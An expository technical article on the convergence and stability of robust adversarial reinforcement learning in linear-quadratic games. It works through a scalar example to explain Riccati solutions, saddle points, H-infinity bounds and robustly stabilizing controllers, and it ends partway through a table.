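# Convergence and stability of robust adversarial training in linear-quadratic games

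## Adversarial training and the linear-quadratic game

Robust adversarial training is a reinforcement learning method for training controllers that still work when conditions differ from those in training. A controller, or policy, is a rule that chooses an action based on the current state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error, mostly in simulation. But simulated masses and friction differ slightly from the real ones, so a policy tuned to the simulator may fail on the real machine. Robust adversarial training therefore adds a second learner, the adversary, which disturbs the system while the controller trains.

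When the system is linear and the cost is quadratic, control theory gives the exact solution of this game. Researchers can then study whether training reaches the right controller and whether the system stays stable during training, both of which are very hard to determine for a neural network steering a walking robot. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that the usual training scheme can fail in both respects, even when the state of the system is a single number.

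### The training procedure

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced this scheme, known as RARL. It relies on the observation that an error in a simulator has much the same effect as an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot behaves as though something were pushing back at its feet. No one can list every way in which simulator and reality might differ, so RARL trains an adversary to find the forces that most reduce the controller's reward. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's.

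1. Draw random starting parameters for both policies.
2. Leave the adversary as it is. Simulate the system with both policies acting, record states, actions and rewards, and use the record to improve the controller. Do this N_K times.
3. Leave the controller as it is. Simulate afresh and improve the adversary in the same way, N_L times.
4. Go back to step 2, for a preset number of rounds.

Zhang, Hu and Başar keep the alternation but let the adversary go first, with N_L adversary updates followed by N_K controller updates. The adversary therefore starts by training against the untrained initial controller, which makes the choice of that controller more important. With N_K = N_L = 1, both policies change together in small steps. When the counts are large, each player comes close to a best response to the opponent's current policy, but that policy is then updated.

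RARL keeps the adversary from simply winning by capping the force it can apply. With a cap of zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the controller from doing its task.

### When a linear system dies out and when it blows up

The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future actions, determines its future. Suppose the state is one number x that follows the rule x' = ax, where x' is the state one step later. After t steps, the state is a^t times its starting value. Starting from 1, it shrinks towards zero when a = 0.5 (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, ...) and grows when a = 2.7 (2.7, 7.29, 19.7, ...), passing a million at the fourteenth step. If a is negative, the state also changes sign at every step, but its magnitude is still multiplied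 by |a|, so the state converges to zero exactly when |a| < 1. The sum of its squares over all time is then finite and equals x₀²/(1 − a²), where x₀ is the starting state.

With a control input u, the system becomes x' = Ax + Bu. Feedback means choosing u from the current state, and a linear feedback policy has the form u = −Kx, where K is the gain. Substituting gives x' = (A − BK)x, which is called the closed loop because it describes the system with the controller on. For example, if A = 2.7 and B = −0.45, any nonzero state grows without bound when there is no control. With feedback, the multiplier becomes 2.7 + 0.45K, which lies between −1 and 1 for any K between about −8.22 and −3.78. The gain has to be negative here because B is. A K in this range is called a stabilizing controller.

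With several state variables, A, B and K are matrices, and the spectral radius of A − BK replaces the size of the multiplier. The spectral radius of a matrix, written ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. The state decays to zero from every starting point exactly when ρ(A − BK) < 1. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of gradient methods in control, restricts the search to gains that satisfy this inequality, because the cost is undefined for all others.

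### The regulator, and learning it by gradient descent

Before the adversary comes in, consider the controller alone. The linear-quadratic regulator is the problem of choosing u to minimize the sum, over all time, of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

where ᵀ marks a transpose and Q and R are positive definite matrices. The first term charges for being away from zero and the second for effort. The best policy is linear, u = −K\*x, and anyone who knows A and B can compute K\* from a Riccati equation, a quadratic matrix equation whose solution P gives the optimal cost x₀ᵀPx₀ from any start. In the scalar example with Q = R = 1, the best gain is about −5.20 and the cost about 32.2 times x₀².

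Reinforcement learning takes a different route. It treats the cost C(K), averaged over random starting states, as a function of the gain and walks downhill. The policy gradient ∇C(K) is the slope of the cost with respect to the entries of K, and the basic update is

K ← K − η∇C(K)

with a small stepsize η. A learner without a model of the system can estimate the slope by nudging K at random and simulating.

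It is not obvious that this works. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give an example with three state variables in which two gains have finite cost but the gain halfway between them has infinite cost. The problem is therefore not convex, and in nonconvex problems in general, downhill steps may end somewhere other than the best point. The cost also rises sharply near the edge of the stabilizing set. In the scalar example, the cost is 89.5x₀² at K = −4 and 776x₀² at K = −3.8, which is barely inside the edge.

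Fazel and colleagues nevertheless proved that policy gradient finds the optimum. Their proof uses gradient domination, which means that the gap between the cost of K and the lowest possible cost is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient. If the gradient is zero, the gap must be zero too, so policy gradient can't get stuck at a suboptimal point. This holds as long as the random starting states cover every direction. A separate argument deals with the steep edge by showing that, away from it, the cost is well-behaved enough for a suitably small constant stepsize to keep lowering the cost. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the optimum then grows only like log(1/ε), and a version that works from simulated trajectories succeeds with high probability. The theorem requires the starting gain to have finite cost, which means it must already stabilize the system. Fazel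 and colleagues suspect that any local search may need this.

They proved a better rate for the natural policy gradient, which corrects the slope for how much the state moves about:

K ← K − η∇C(K)Σ⁻¹

Σ is the state correlation matrix, the expected sum of xxᵀ over a trajectory. The general method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change of parameters changes the policy's behaviour. For linear policies with Gaussian noise, this inverse reduces to Σ⁻¹. In the scalar example with x₀² = 1, moving from K = −4 to K = −3.8 multiplies the plain gradient by about a hundred, from 339 to roughly 34,400. The natural gradient grows only about tenfold, from 64 to 684, because it divides out Σ, which also grows about tenfold as the state takes longer to decay near the edge of stability.

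### Adding the adversary

The linear-quadratic game, or LQ game, gives the adversary an input w of its own. The state now follows

x' = Ax + Bu + Cw

and the players fight over the sum, over all time, of

xᵀQx + uᵀR_u u − wᵀR_w w

which the controller minimizes and the adversary maximizes. The first two terms are those of the regulator. The third is the price of disturbance. It carries a minus sign because the adversary wants the total to be large, so every push it makes counts against it.

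Unless the disturbance is penalized, the adversary can raise the cost without limit by enlarging it. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) makes this point for deep reinforcement learning, where learning then becomes unstable. For a scalar example, let C = −0.15, let the system rest at zero, and let the controller use the regulator's gain of −5.20. A single disturbance of size w moves the state to −0.15w, and bringing it back adds 32.2 × 0.0225w², or about 0.72w², to the cost. With R_w = 2.0736, the penalty is 2.07w², so the adversary does better to leave the system alone. A long run of well-timed disturbances raises the cost more per unit of penalty than a single one, and whether the penalty is still large enough depends on the controller's gain.

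In the control-theory convention R_w = γ²I, the value 2.0736 corresponds to an attenuation level of γ = 1.44. A smaller γ penalizes disturbances less, which makes the adversary stronger. RARL caps the disturbance instead of penalizing it, and this difference affects which conclusions from the linear game apply to a simulated robot.

Both players again use linear policies, u = −Kx and w = −Lx. The closed loop is A − BK − CL, and a pair (K, L) for which its spectral radius is below 1 is a stabilizing pair. The example that Zhang, Hu and Başar use to exhibit the trouble with alternating training has these values:

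| A | B | C | Q | R_u | R_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | −0.45 | −0.15 | 1 | 1 | 2.0736 |

The closed-loop multiplier is then 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. A unit of K moves it three times as far as a unit of L, so the controller has the better lever, but it also has an explosive system to hold down. For a stabilizing pair the whole game fits in one formula:

C(K, L) = x₀² (1 + K² − 2.0736L²) / (1 − (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)²)

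Training in this game means moving K down the slope of C(K, L) and L up it. In natural-gradient form the updates are

K ← K − η∇_K C(K, L)Σ⁻¹ and L ← L + η∇_L C(K, L)Σ⁻¹

with Σ now computed under both policies. RARL performs the second update N_L times with K fixed, then the first N_K times with L fixed, and starts over. If all goes well it should settle at the saddle point, the pair from which neither player gains by deviating alone, which here is K\* = −5.4957 and L\* = 0.8834.

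### Why a solved game is a good test

Those two numbers come from a Riccati equation, with no learning involved, and this is the main advantage of the LQ game. When a neural-network policy does badly after adversarial training, the cause may be the network, noisy gradient estimates, too little data or the alternation itself. In the linear game, one can compute the gradients exactly and compare the final gains with the true ones, so if training fails, the training scheme is the likely cause. Researchers still use the game this way. In the simulations of *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026), a learner that does not know the dynamics learns gains that approach their true values.

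The other reason is that smooth nonlinear systems are approximately linear close to an operating point. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, therefore suggest that theory for the linear game may help explain the local behaviour of more general control problems. If a training scheme fails on a system whose state is a single number, even with perfect gradients, we shouldn't assume it is safe on a harder one. Success in the linear game is much weaker evidence about how the scheme will behave with neural networks.

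Researchers used the linear game as a check before RARL. The game comes from H-infinity control, the branch of control theory that designs for the worst disturbance instead of the average one. Its practitioners had long treated modelling error as a disturbance fed back into the system, and had recast the design problem as a game between a controller and nature, the subject of a standard book by Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard. Morimoto and Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper that grew into a 2005 journal article. They trained an "actor" and a "disturber" together, with a term γ²wᵀw to penalize disturbance, and noted that no suitable policies exist if γ is too small.

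Morimoto and Doya first tested a pendulum linearized around its upright position, with γ = 2. The learned value function converged to the Riccati solution, and both players' gains came close to it. This is encouraging, but the learner started from a controller designed beforehand to stabilize the pendulum, "for stable learning". In the full nonlinear task of swinging the pendulum up, a controller trained with a one-kilogram pendulum also managed a three-kilogram one with thirty times the friction, which an ordinary reinforcement-learning controller could not do.

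In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto and colleagues extend Morimoto and Doya's method, replacing the earlier function approximators with neural networks and updating them with trust region policy optimization, then a standard algorithm. They reported better robustness than ordinary training on several simulated robots. However, RARL draws both initial policies at random instead of using the stabilizing start from the pendulum work. Three years later, Zhang, Hu and Başar studied the method in the linear game and found that the start matters a great deal. RARL has still remained popular. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it a dominant paradigm in robust reinforcement learning and cite instability in the linear-quadratic case among its known problems.

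## What the saddle point of the game guarantees

The saddle-point controller of the LQ game bounds how much any disturbance can raise the cost, and this bound means the controller can tolerate some error in the model. The bound comes from the same Riccati equation that yields K\* and L\*.

### The Riccati equation of the game

Suppose that xᵀPx is the total cost from state x onward when both players play optimally. Then xᵀPx must equal the cost of one step plus the total cost from the next state onward, and this condition determines P.

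Write y = Ax + Bu for the state the system would reach if the adversary did nothing. The adversary adds Cw and chooses w to maximize

(y + Cw)ᵀP(y + Cw) − wᵀR_w w

The part that is quadratic in w is −wᵀ(R_w − CᵀPC)w. If the matrix R_w − CᵀPC is positive definite, very large disturbances cost the adversary more than they bring in, and there is exactly one best w. If it has a negative eigenvalue, the adversary can always gain by pushing harder in that direction, and the maximum is infinite. When the condition holds, the maximum is yᵀP̃y, with

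P̃ = P + PC(R_w − CᵀPC)⁻¹CᵀP

The controller now faces an ordinary regulator problem, except that P̃ takes the place of P. The equilibrium gains are therefore

K\* = (R_u + BᵀP̃B)⁻¹BᵀP̃A

L\* = −(R_w − CᵀPC)⁻¹CᵀP(A − BK\*)

and P has to satisfy

P = Q + AᵀP̃A − AᵀP̃B(R_u + BᵀP̃B)⁻¹BᵀP̃A

This is the game Riccati equation. Zhang, Yang and Başar write it as a single, algebraically equivalent block-matrix formula. They assume that it has a minimal positive definite solution with R_w − CᵀPC positive definite. Under that assumption, the game has a value, meaning that minimizing first and maximizing first give the same number, and (K\*, L\*) is a stabilizing pair. As the penalty on disturbances grows without bound, P̃ approaches P and the formulas reduce to those of the regulator.

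In the scalar example the equation reduces to

P = 1 + 7.29P / (1 + sP), with s = B²/R_u − C²/R_w = 0.2025 − 0.01085 = 0.19165

Multiplying out gives the quadratic sP² − (6.29 + s)P − 1 = 0. One root is negative and the other is P ≈ 33.97. The condition holds, since R_w − C²P = 2.0736 − 0.7644 = 1.309. Then P̃ ≈ 53.81, and the two formulas give K\* = −5.4957 and L\* = 0.8834.

Because C is negative, the disturbance w = −0.8834x pushes the state away from zero, adding about 0.13x at every step. This raises the closed-loop multiplier from 0.227 to 0.359. To compensate, the controller uses a stronger gain than the regulator's −5.20. The value of the game is 33.97x₀², compared with 32.2x₀² for the regulator without an adversary.

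### A bound that holds for every disturbance

Let the controller play u = −K\*x, and let w be anything at all. Completing the square in the Riccati equation shows that the cost of a single step equals

xᵀPx − x'ᵀPx' − (w + L\*x)ᵀ(R_w − CᵀPC)(w + L\*x)

Summing over time cancels the first two terms between consecutive steps, leaving x₀ᵀPx₀ minus nonnegative quantities. So the total can't exceed x₀ᵀPx₀, and any departure by the adversary from w = −L\*x reduces the total. In the scalar example, the reduction is 1.309(w + 0.8834x)² at each step.

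If the system starts at rest, then x₀ = 0 and the inequality becomes

Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀR_u u) ≤ Σ wᵀR_w w

With R_w = γ²I, the right-hand side is γ² times the energy of the disturbance, meaning its sum of squares over time. Solving the game with this R_w produces a controller that amplifies disturbances by a factor of at most γ, so the choice of R_w sets the attenuation level.

The argument doesn't depend on how w is generated. w may be random, vary with time, or depend nonlinearly on the state, even though the best disturbance is linear. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) therefore suggest interpreting Cw as the error from approximating a nonlinear system by a linear one.

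The H-infinity norm measures the amplification exactly. Collect the weighted state and control in one output z, so that |z|² = xᵀQx + uᵀR_u u, and start from rest. The norm, written ‖T(K)‖∞, is the largest possible ratio of the size of z to the size of w, each measured as the square root of its energy. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, define it through frequencies, as the peak over all θ of the largest singular value of the transfer function from w to z. Here that function is

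(Q + KᵀR_uK)^½ (e^{iθ}I − A + BK)⁻¹C

With a single state variable the peak has a simple form:

‖T(K)‖∞ = 0.15√(1 + K²) / (1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|)

The worst disturbance is constant if the closed-loop multiplier a = A − BK is positive, and alternates in sign if a is negative. In the positive case, a constant disturbance of size w moves the state to Cw/(1 − a) and holds it there. For K\* the multiplier is 0.227, so a constant disturbance of size 1 displaces the state by 0.194 and produces an output of size 1.08. The H-infinity norm at the saddle point is therefore 1.08, well below the guaranteed bound of 1.44.

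This number would never appear in a simulation that starts from rest and uses the equilibrium adversary. The adversary's policy is w = −0.8834x, so at x = 0 it applies no disturbance and the system stays at rest. Robustness depends on no other disturbance giving the adversary a payoff above zero.

### From disturbances to model error

The bound so far concerns an outside disturbance. The small-gain theorem extends it to model error, which one can write as a disturbance w that the system itself generates from z. If the H-infinity norm is below γ and the error turns z into w with a gain below 1/γ, the product of the two gains is less than 1. A signal then shrinks each time it goes round the loop, so its contributions have a finite sum, like a geometric series, and the system remains stable. Zhang and colleagues state this result in the mixed-design paper for any stable error of that size.

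Suppose the true A in the scalar example is not 2.7. The guarantee at γ = 1.44 allows an error with gain up to 1/1.44 ≈ 0.69. Since |z| = 5.59|x| under K\* and the error enters through C, A may be off by 0.15 × 0.69 × 5.59 ≈ 0.58. The actual norm of 1.08 extends the margin to 0.77, which is exactly the increase in A that brings the multiplier to 1. The regulator's margin is 0.64. If the true A were 3.4, the state would grow by 6 percent per step under the regulator and shrink by 7 percent under the saddle-point controller.

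The multiplier gives these margins directly when the error in A is fixed. The small-gain argument also covers errors that vary with time, depend nonlinearly on the state or have memory, for which the multiplier isn't enough. With several state variables, unlike in the scalar case, the bound covers only errors that can enter through C. For example, if C describes a force on a robot's torso, the game gives no bound for a modelling error at the ankle whose effect no torso force could reproduce.

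### How small γ can be

A smaller γ gives a stronger guarantee, but below a certain level no controller can achieve it. We can calculate this level by hand in the scalar example. As γ falls, R_w − C²P shrinks towards zero and P̃ grows without bound. The controller's objective is then almost entirely to make y = Ax + Bu zero, so K\* approaches A/B = −6, the gain that brings an undisturbed state to zero in one step. The cost with this gain is (1 + 36)x₀², so P = 37 in this limit. The condition fails when γ² = C²P = 0.0225 × 37 = 0.8325, which gives γ ≈ 0.912.

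Below this level, the quadratic can still have a positive root. At γ = 0.9, for example, it has the positive root P ≈ 37.15, but R_w − C²P = 0.81 − 0.836 is negative. The maximum over w is then infinite, so the root is not the value of any game.

In matrix problems the threshold is harder to find. Cai and Cao (2023), in *On the Value of Linear Quadratic Zero-sum Difference Games with Multiplicative Randomness*, point out that earlier work on the game requires R_w − CᵀPC to be positive definite without giving an explicit range of R_w that satisfies this condition. Because P depends on R_w and usually has no closed form, one has to solve the Riccati equation for each candidate R_w to check the condition.

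In the example, 0.912 is also the smallest H-infinity norm that any gain achieves, again at K = −6. The saddle point of a given game doesn't necessarily minimize the norm. At γ = 1.44, for example, its norm is 1.08. The table compares the regulator, two saddle points and the limiting controller. Its last column gives the cost from x₀ = 1 without disturbances.

| Controller | K | H-infinity norm | Largest true A it tolerates | Undisturbed cost |
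|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | −5.20 | 1.24 | 3.34 | 32.2 |
| Saddle point, γ = 1.44 | −5.50 | 1.08 | 3.47 | 32.9 |
| Saddle point, γ = 1 | −5.85 | 0.95 | 3.63 | 35.4 |
| Limit, γ → 0.912 | −6 | 0.912 | 3.70 | 37.0 |

In this example, the ordinary regulator, trained without an adversary, has a norm of 1.24 and so meets the game's attenuation level of 1.44. The saddle point still differs from this regulator because the game minimizes the worst case of the cost minus a penalty on the adversary's disturbances, and meeting the level is only a condition for that worst case to be finite. A controller that meets the level is called robustly stabilizing, a property that will be important for where training may start. Getting the smallest possible norm requires minimizing it directly or lowering γ towards its limit.

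### The price in average performance

The last column of the table can also be used to compare the controllers under ordinary random noise. If independent noise with variance σ² is added to the state at every step, the long-run average cost per step is σ² times the number shown. This cost is about 2 percent higher than the regulator's for the saddle point at γ = 1.44, about 10 percent higher for the one at γ = 1, and about 15 percent higher for the limiting controller.

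At γ = 1.44 the tradeoff looks favorable. Compared with the regulator, the saddle-point controller adds 0.7x₀² to the cost of undisturbed runs. Against an adversary that plays its best response under a disturbance penalty of γ² = 2.0736, it lowers the cost from 35.5x₀² to 34.0x₀². Going from γ = 1 to the limit is a much worse tradeoff, since it adds 1.6x₀² to the undisturbed cost and lowers the norm by only 0.04.

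Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, bounded the extra cost of using the game controller at level γ instead of the regulator when both face plain random noise. Their upper and lower bounds, which hold for general linear systems, both scale as σ²/γ⁴. In the scalar example, lowering γ from 1.44 to 1 multiplies the extra cost by 4.6, close to the 4.3 predicted by 1/γ⁴ scaling.

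The remaining factors in the bounds depend on controllability, which measures how far an input of given energy can move the state. The upper bound is small when the control input can move the state easily in every direction, and the lower bound is large when disturbances can push the state of the regulator's closed loop far in some direction. A designer who knows the system can therefore estimate beforehand whether robustness will require only a small sacrifice in performance.

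In the same paper, Lee and colleagues cap the average power of the disturbance over time, whereas RARL caps the force at each step. Their system is also subject to random noise, which the adversary can see. They prove that the best controller is again the game controller at some level γ, which they find by bisection. A higher cap leads to a smaller γ. Capping average power therefore leads to the same family of controllers as penalizing the disturbance. The right γ depends on the noise, whereas the plain regulator is the same for any noise level.

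### Two other problems with the same solution

The saddle-point controller also solves a problem that has no adversary in it. In risk-sensitive control, the disturbance is Gaussian noise and the controller minimizes

lim (1/T)(2/β) log E exp[(β/2) Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀR_u u)]

where the sum runs over T steps and β > 0 sets the aversion to risk. For small β this is approximately the average cost plus β/4 times its variance per step. The exponential gives great weight to rare, expensive runs.

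The connection with the game follows from setting β = 1/γ² and writing the noise as Cw, where each component of w has variance 1. The probability density of a noise sequence is then proportional to exp(−½Σ|w|²). Multiplying this density by the exponential of the cost, exp((β/2)Σ|z|²), gives an exponent of (β/2)(Σ|z|² − γ²Σ|w|²), which is the objective of the game up to a constant factor. The game's penalty on large disturbances therefore corresponds to the low probability of large noise in the risk-sensitive problem.

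Zhang and colleagues give the exact cost in the mixed-design paper. It is finite only for stabilizing gains with ‖T(K)‖∞ < γ, for which it equals −γ² log det(I − γ⁻²P_K CCᵀ), where P_K is the cost matrix of K against the adversary's best response. This cost increases with P_K, and K\* minimizes P_K, so both problems have the same best gain. In the scalar example, K\* = −5.4957 is the best gain for a risk parameter of β = 1/2.0736 ≈ 0.48. If β exceeds about 1.2, the risk-sensitive cost is infinite for every controller, which is the same limit as γ ≈ 0.912.

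Mixed H₂/H-infinity design is the other related problem. The H₂ cost is the average cost under random noise, and the natural version of the problem is to minimize it among stabilizing controllers whose H-infinity norm stays below a chosen level. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H₂/H∞ Control* (Pai, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes that version as hard to solve. In continuous time, the paper follows the classical approach of replacing the H₂ cost with an upper bound computed from a Riccati equation. The bound exceeds the true cost because the Riccati equation has an extra positive term that represents the worst-case disturbance.

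The game is equivalent to the version of the problem that uses the upper bound, and in the example this changes the solution. The regulator has norm 1.24, so it satisfies the constraint at level 1.44, and no controller has a lower average cost. It therefore solves the problem of minimizing the average cost itself under the constraint, while the saddle-point gain of −5.50 solves the version with the upper bound. The equivalence also requires the same output z to measure both average performance and robustness. Pai and colleagues also treat the more general case of two different outputs, which suits a designer who wants, say, low fuel use on average but a guarantee on position error.

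### Only stabilizing pairs count

A saddle point requires two inequalities. The first is that no disturbance raises the cost above 33.97x₀² while the controller plays K\*, and the second is that no controller brings the cost below that value while the adversary plays L\*. Completing the square proved the first without any restriction on w, but the second fails if the controller may choose any gain.

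If the adversary is fixed at L\* = 0.8834 and the controller does nothing (K = 0), the state grows by a factor of 2.83 per step. The cost of each step is (Q − L\*²R_w)x² = (1 − 1.618)x² ≈ −0.62x². It is negative because the adversary's policy disturbs in proportion to the state, and the penalty on that disturbance exceeds the state cost. From x₀ = 1, the first three steps contribute −0.62, −4.96 and −39.8, and the total goes to minus infinity. The controller can therefore make its formal cost arbitrarily low by letting the system diverge.

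With a gain of K = −0.786, every step has zero cost, but the state still grows by a factor of about 2.5 per step. So a finite total cost, even one below the value of the game, is no evidence that the system is stable. The regulator's cost, by contrast, is finite only for stabilizing gains.

Zhang, Yang and Başar exclude such cases by assuming that Q − L\*ᵀR_wL\* is positive definite. The controller's cost is then infinite whenever the state diverges, and (K\*, L\*) is a saddle point among all policies. The scalar example violates this assumption. Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, call the assumption nonstandard and drop it. They define an equilibrium as a stabilizing pair for which the saddle-point inequalities hold under every deviation that keeps the closed loop stable. To enforce this restriction,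 they suggest giving each player an infinite loss for choosing a gain for which no gain of the opponent's stabilizes the system.

With this restriction, linear policies are enough. Bu and colleagues cite a result from H-infinity theory about the game over all control and disturbance signals that have finite energy and keep the state's energy finite. If this game has a unique saddle point from every starting state, a pair of linear gains attains it.

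The restriction does little to weaken the robustness guarantee, which rests on the first inequality, but the adversary can no longer secure 33.97x₀² with a fixed gain. Cai and Cao note that in deterministic games the policies derived from the minimal Riccati solution usually attain only the upper value, the best bound the controller can enforce, and so don't form a saddle point. For their own, more general game, they construct policies that follow the steady gains up to a certain time and then switch to time-varying ones. These form a saddle point among policies that keep the state's growth rate within a prescribed limit.

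In the scalar example, an adversary can do nearly as well by planning its disturbances for a horizon of six steps and applying none afterwards. This guarantees it at least 33.94x₀² against every controller, including those that let the state diverge. After the sixth step there is no disturbance penalty to offset the state terms, so a diverging state greatly increases the objective that the controller is trying to minimize.

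Gradient descent with small steps from K\* would not reach the loophole either, as long as the adversary stays at L\*. The stabilizing gains against that adversary lie between about −8.52 and −4.07, and the cost rises to plus infinity at both ends. The gains that drive the cost to minus infinity lie between −0.786 and 0.786, beyond the barrier at −4.07. During alternating training, the adversary moves away from L\*, and the barrier may not remain.

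## Stabilizing and robustly stabilizing controllers

Both players' gains change during training, so a controller that keeps the system stable against one adversary may fail against the next. Three properties of a controller gain must therefore be distinguished, namely whether it stabilizes the undisturbed system, the system with a particular adversary, and the system with an adversary that responds as well as it can.

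A gain K is stabilizing if A − BK has spectral radius below 1, and a pair (K, L) is stabilizing if A − BK − CL has spectral radius below 1. In the scalar example, the stabilizing gains lie between about −8.22 and −3.78, and the stabilizing pairs form a strip between two parallel lines in the plane of K and L. A stabilizing K can belong to a pair that is not stabilizing. At K = −4.6, the multiplier is 0.63 without a disturbance, but an adversary with L = 3 raises it to 1.08. A K that is not stabilizing can also belong to a stabilizing pair. At K = −3.5, the multiplier is 1.125 without a disturbance, but an adversary with L = −2 lowers it to 0.825 because it pushes the state towards zero.

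A gain K is robustly stabilizing if it is stabilizing and the adversary has a best response to it that leaves the system stable. This property depends only on K, since K determines the best response. Some linear adversaries can still destabilize the system under such a K. For example, K = −6.6 is robustly stabilizing, but L = −6 brings the multiplier to −1.17 and the state diverges. An adversary that maximizes the total would not choose this L, because the disturbance penalty then exceeds the controller's cost at every step and the total goes to minus infinity.

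### When the adversary has a best response

With K fixed, the adversary faces a regulator problem whose objective penalizes effort, as usual, but rewards a large state instead of penalizing it. Such a problem may have no solution. In the scalar example, whether a solution exists depends on whether the disturbance penalty exceeds the controller's cost before the loop reaches the edge of stability as L moves away from zero.

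The cost of one step is (1 + K² − 2.0736L²)x². At K = −4.6, the multiplier reaches 1 when L = 0.37/0.15 ≈ 2.47, so the state no longer decays. The cost per step is still positive there, at 9.5x², so the total cost grows without bound as L approaches 2.47, and the adversary has no best response.

At K = −6.6 the controller overshoots, with a multiplier of −0.27, so the adversary gains most by pushing the state further past zero. The multiplier reaches −1 at L ≈ −4.87, where the cost per step is negative, at −4.6x². The total cost falls to minus infinity as L approaches either end of the stable range, so it has a maximum in between.

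To find the maximum, one can repeat the one-step argument from the game with K held fixed. Let P_K be the matrix for which x₀ᵀP_Kx₀ is the most the adversary can achieve against K. It satisfies

P_K = Q + KᵀR_uK + (A − BK)ᵀP̃_K(A − BK)

with P̃_K formed from P_K as P̃ was from P. The best response is

L(K) = −(R_w − CᵀP_KC)⁻¹CᵀP_K(A − BK)

With one state variable, write a = 2.7 + 0.45K and q = 1 + K². The Riccati equation becomes the quadratic

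0.0225P² − [2.0736(1 − a²) + 0.0225q]P + 2.0736q = 0

At K = −4.6, a² = 0.3969 and q = 22.16, so the equation is 0.0225P² − 1.749P + 45.95 = 0. Its discriminant is 3.060 − 4.136 = −1.076, so the equation has no real solution. Zhang and colleagues use this gain as their example of a stabilizing controller that fails, and note that Matlab also reports the equation as unsolvable.

At K = −6.6, a² = 0.0729 and q = 44.56. The equation is 0.0225P² − 2.925P + 92.40 = 0, with discriminant 0.240 and solutions 54.12 and 75.88. The smaller one gives R_w − C²P = 0.856 and

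L(K) = −(−0.15 × 54.12 × −0.27) / 0.856 ≈ −2.56

The multiplier against this adversary is −0.27 − 0.38 = −0.65, so the system remains stable.

The larger solution also makes R_w − C²P positive, at 0.366, but it gives L = −8.39 and a multiplier of −1.53. This solution doesn't describe the value of any stable play, so Zhang and colleagues require the minimal solution of the Riccati equation in their definition.

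### Three forms of the same condition

Robust stability has two other forms besides the Riccati equation. The result that connects them is the bounded real lemma, a standard theorem of control theory. For a stabilizing K, the following statements are equivalent:

- The Riccati equation has a positive semidefinite solution P_K for which R_w − CᵀP_KC is positive definite and A − BK − CL(K) is stable.
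- Some positive definite P makes the matrix M(P, K) negative definite. Its diagonal blocks are Q + KᵀR_uK + (A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK) − P and CᵀPC − R_w, and its upper off-diagonal block is (A − BK)ᵀPC.
- The weighted H-infinity norm is below 1. This is the norm from the previous section with C replaced by CR_w^(−½), so for R_w = γ²I it equals ‖T(K)‖∞/γ.

The matrix inequality is easiest to understand as a claim about a single step. It holds exactly when

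xᵀ(Q + KᵀR_uK)x − wᵀR_w w < xᵀPx − x'ᵀPx'

for every x and w that are not both zero. The left-hand side is the adversary's gain from the step, and the inequality limits it to less than the drop in xᵀPx. If the system starts at rest, xᵀPx starts at zero and can never go below zero, so the adversary's total gain is negative for every nonzero disturbance. Because the inequality is strict, it leaves a margin, which puts the weighted norm below 1. Setting w = 0 shows that xᵀPx shrinks at every step without a disturbance, so the inequality also guarantees that K is stabilizing.

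Now suppose that the norm is below 1 and the system starts from x₀. If the adversary multiplies its whole disturbance by s, the penalty exceeds the disturbance's own contribution to the cost by an amount that grows like s², while the interaction between the disturbance and the starting state grows only like s. Making the disturbance too large therefore reduces the adversary's gain, so the gain has a finite maximum, and the one-step argument yields the Riccati equation for this maximum.

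The Riccati equation means that the single-step inequality holds with equality at the adversary's best w. Because the system is stable under this best response, we can make the inequality strict by adding a small, suitably chosen positive definite matrix to P_K, which completes the cycle of implications.

In the scalar example, the quadratic above shows all of this at once. Its left-hand side is a parabola in P, which is zero at the solutions of the Riccati equation and negative between them. At K = −6.6, any P between 54.12 and 75.88 satisfies the matrix inequality. At K = −4.6 the parabola never reaches zero, so neither the equation nor the inequality has a solution. To bring in the norm, let c = 0.15√(1 + K²). The discriminant then factors into

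[(1.44 − c)² − 1.44²a²] × [(1.44 + c)² − 1.44²a²]

For every stabilizing K, the second factor is positive and c is below 1.44. The discriminant is therefore positive exactly when c < 1.44(1 − |a|), which is the condition for the weighted norm to be below 1.

For a given K, the matrix inequality is linear in P, so standard semidefinite programming software can check it. The norm has the clearest meaning of these statements, but Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) point out in *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* that it is hard to impose on a gain during learning because it is defined in the frequency domain.

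### Which gains qualify

The edges of the robustly stabilizing set are the gains for which the weighted norm is exactly 1:

0.15√(1 + K²) = 1.44(1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|)

Squaring both sides gives one quadratic for K above −6, where the multiplier is positive, and another for K below −6. The solutions that satisfy the original equation are −4.95 and −6.66. The robustly stabilizing gains lie between them and make up less than two fifths of the stabilizing range.

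| K | Undisturbed multiplier | Weighted norm | P_K | Best response L(K) | Multiplier against L(K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.33 | none | none | – |
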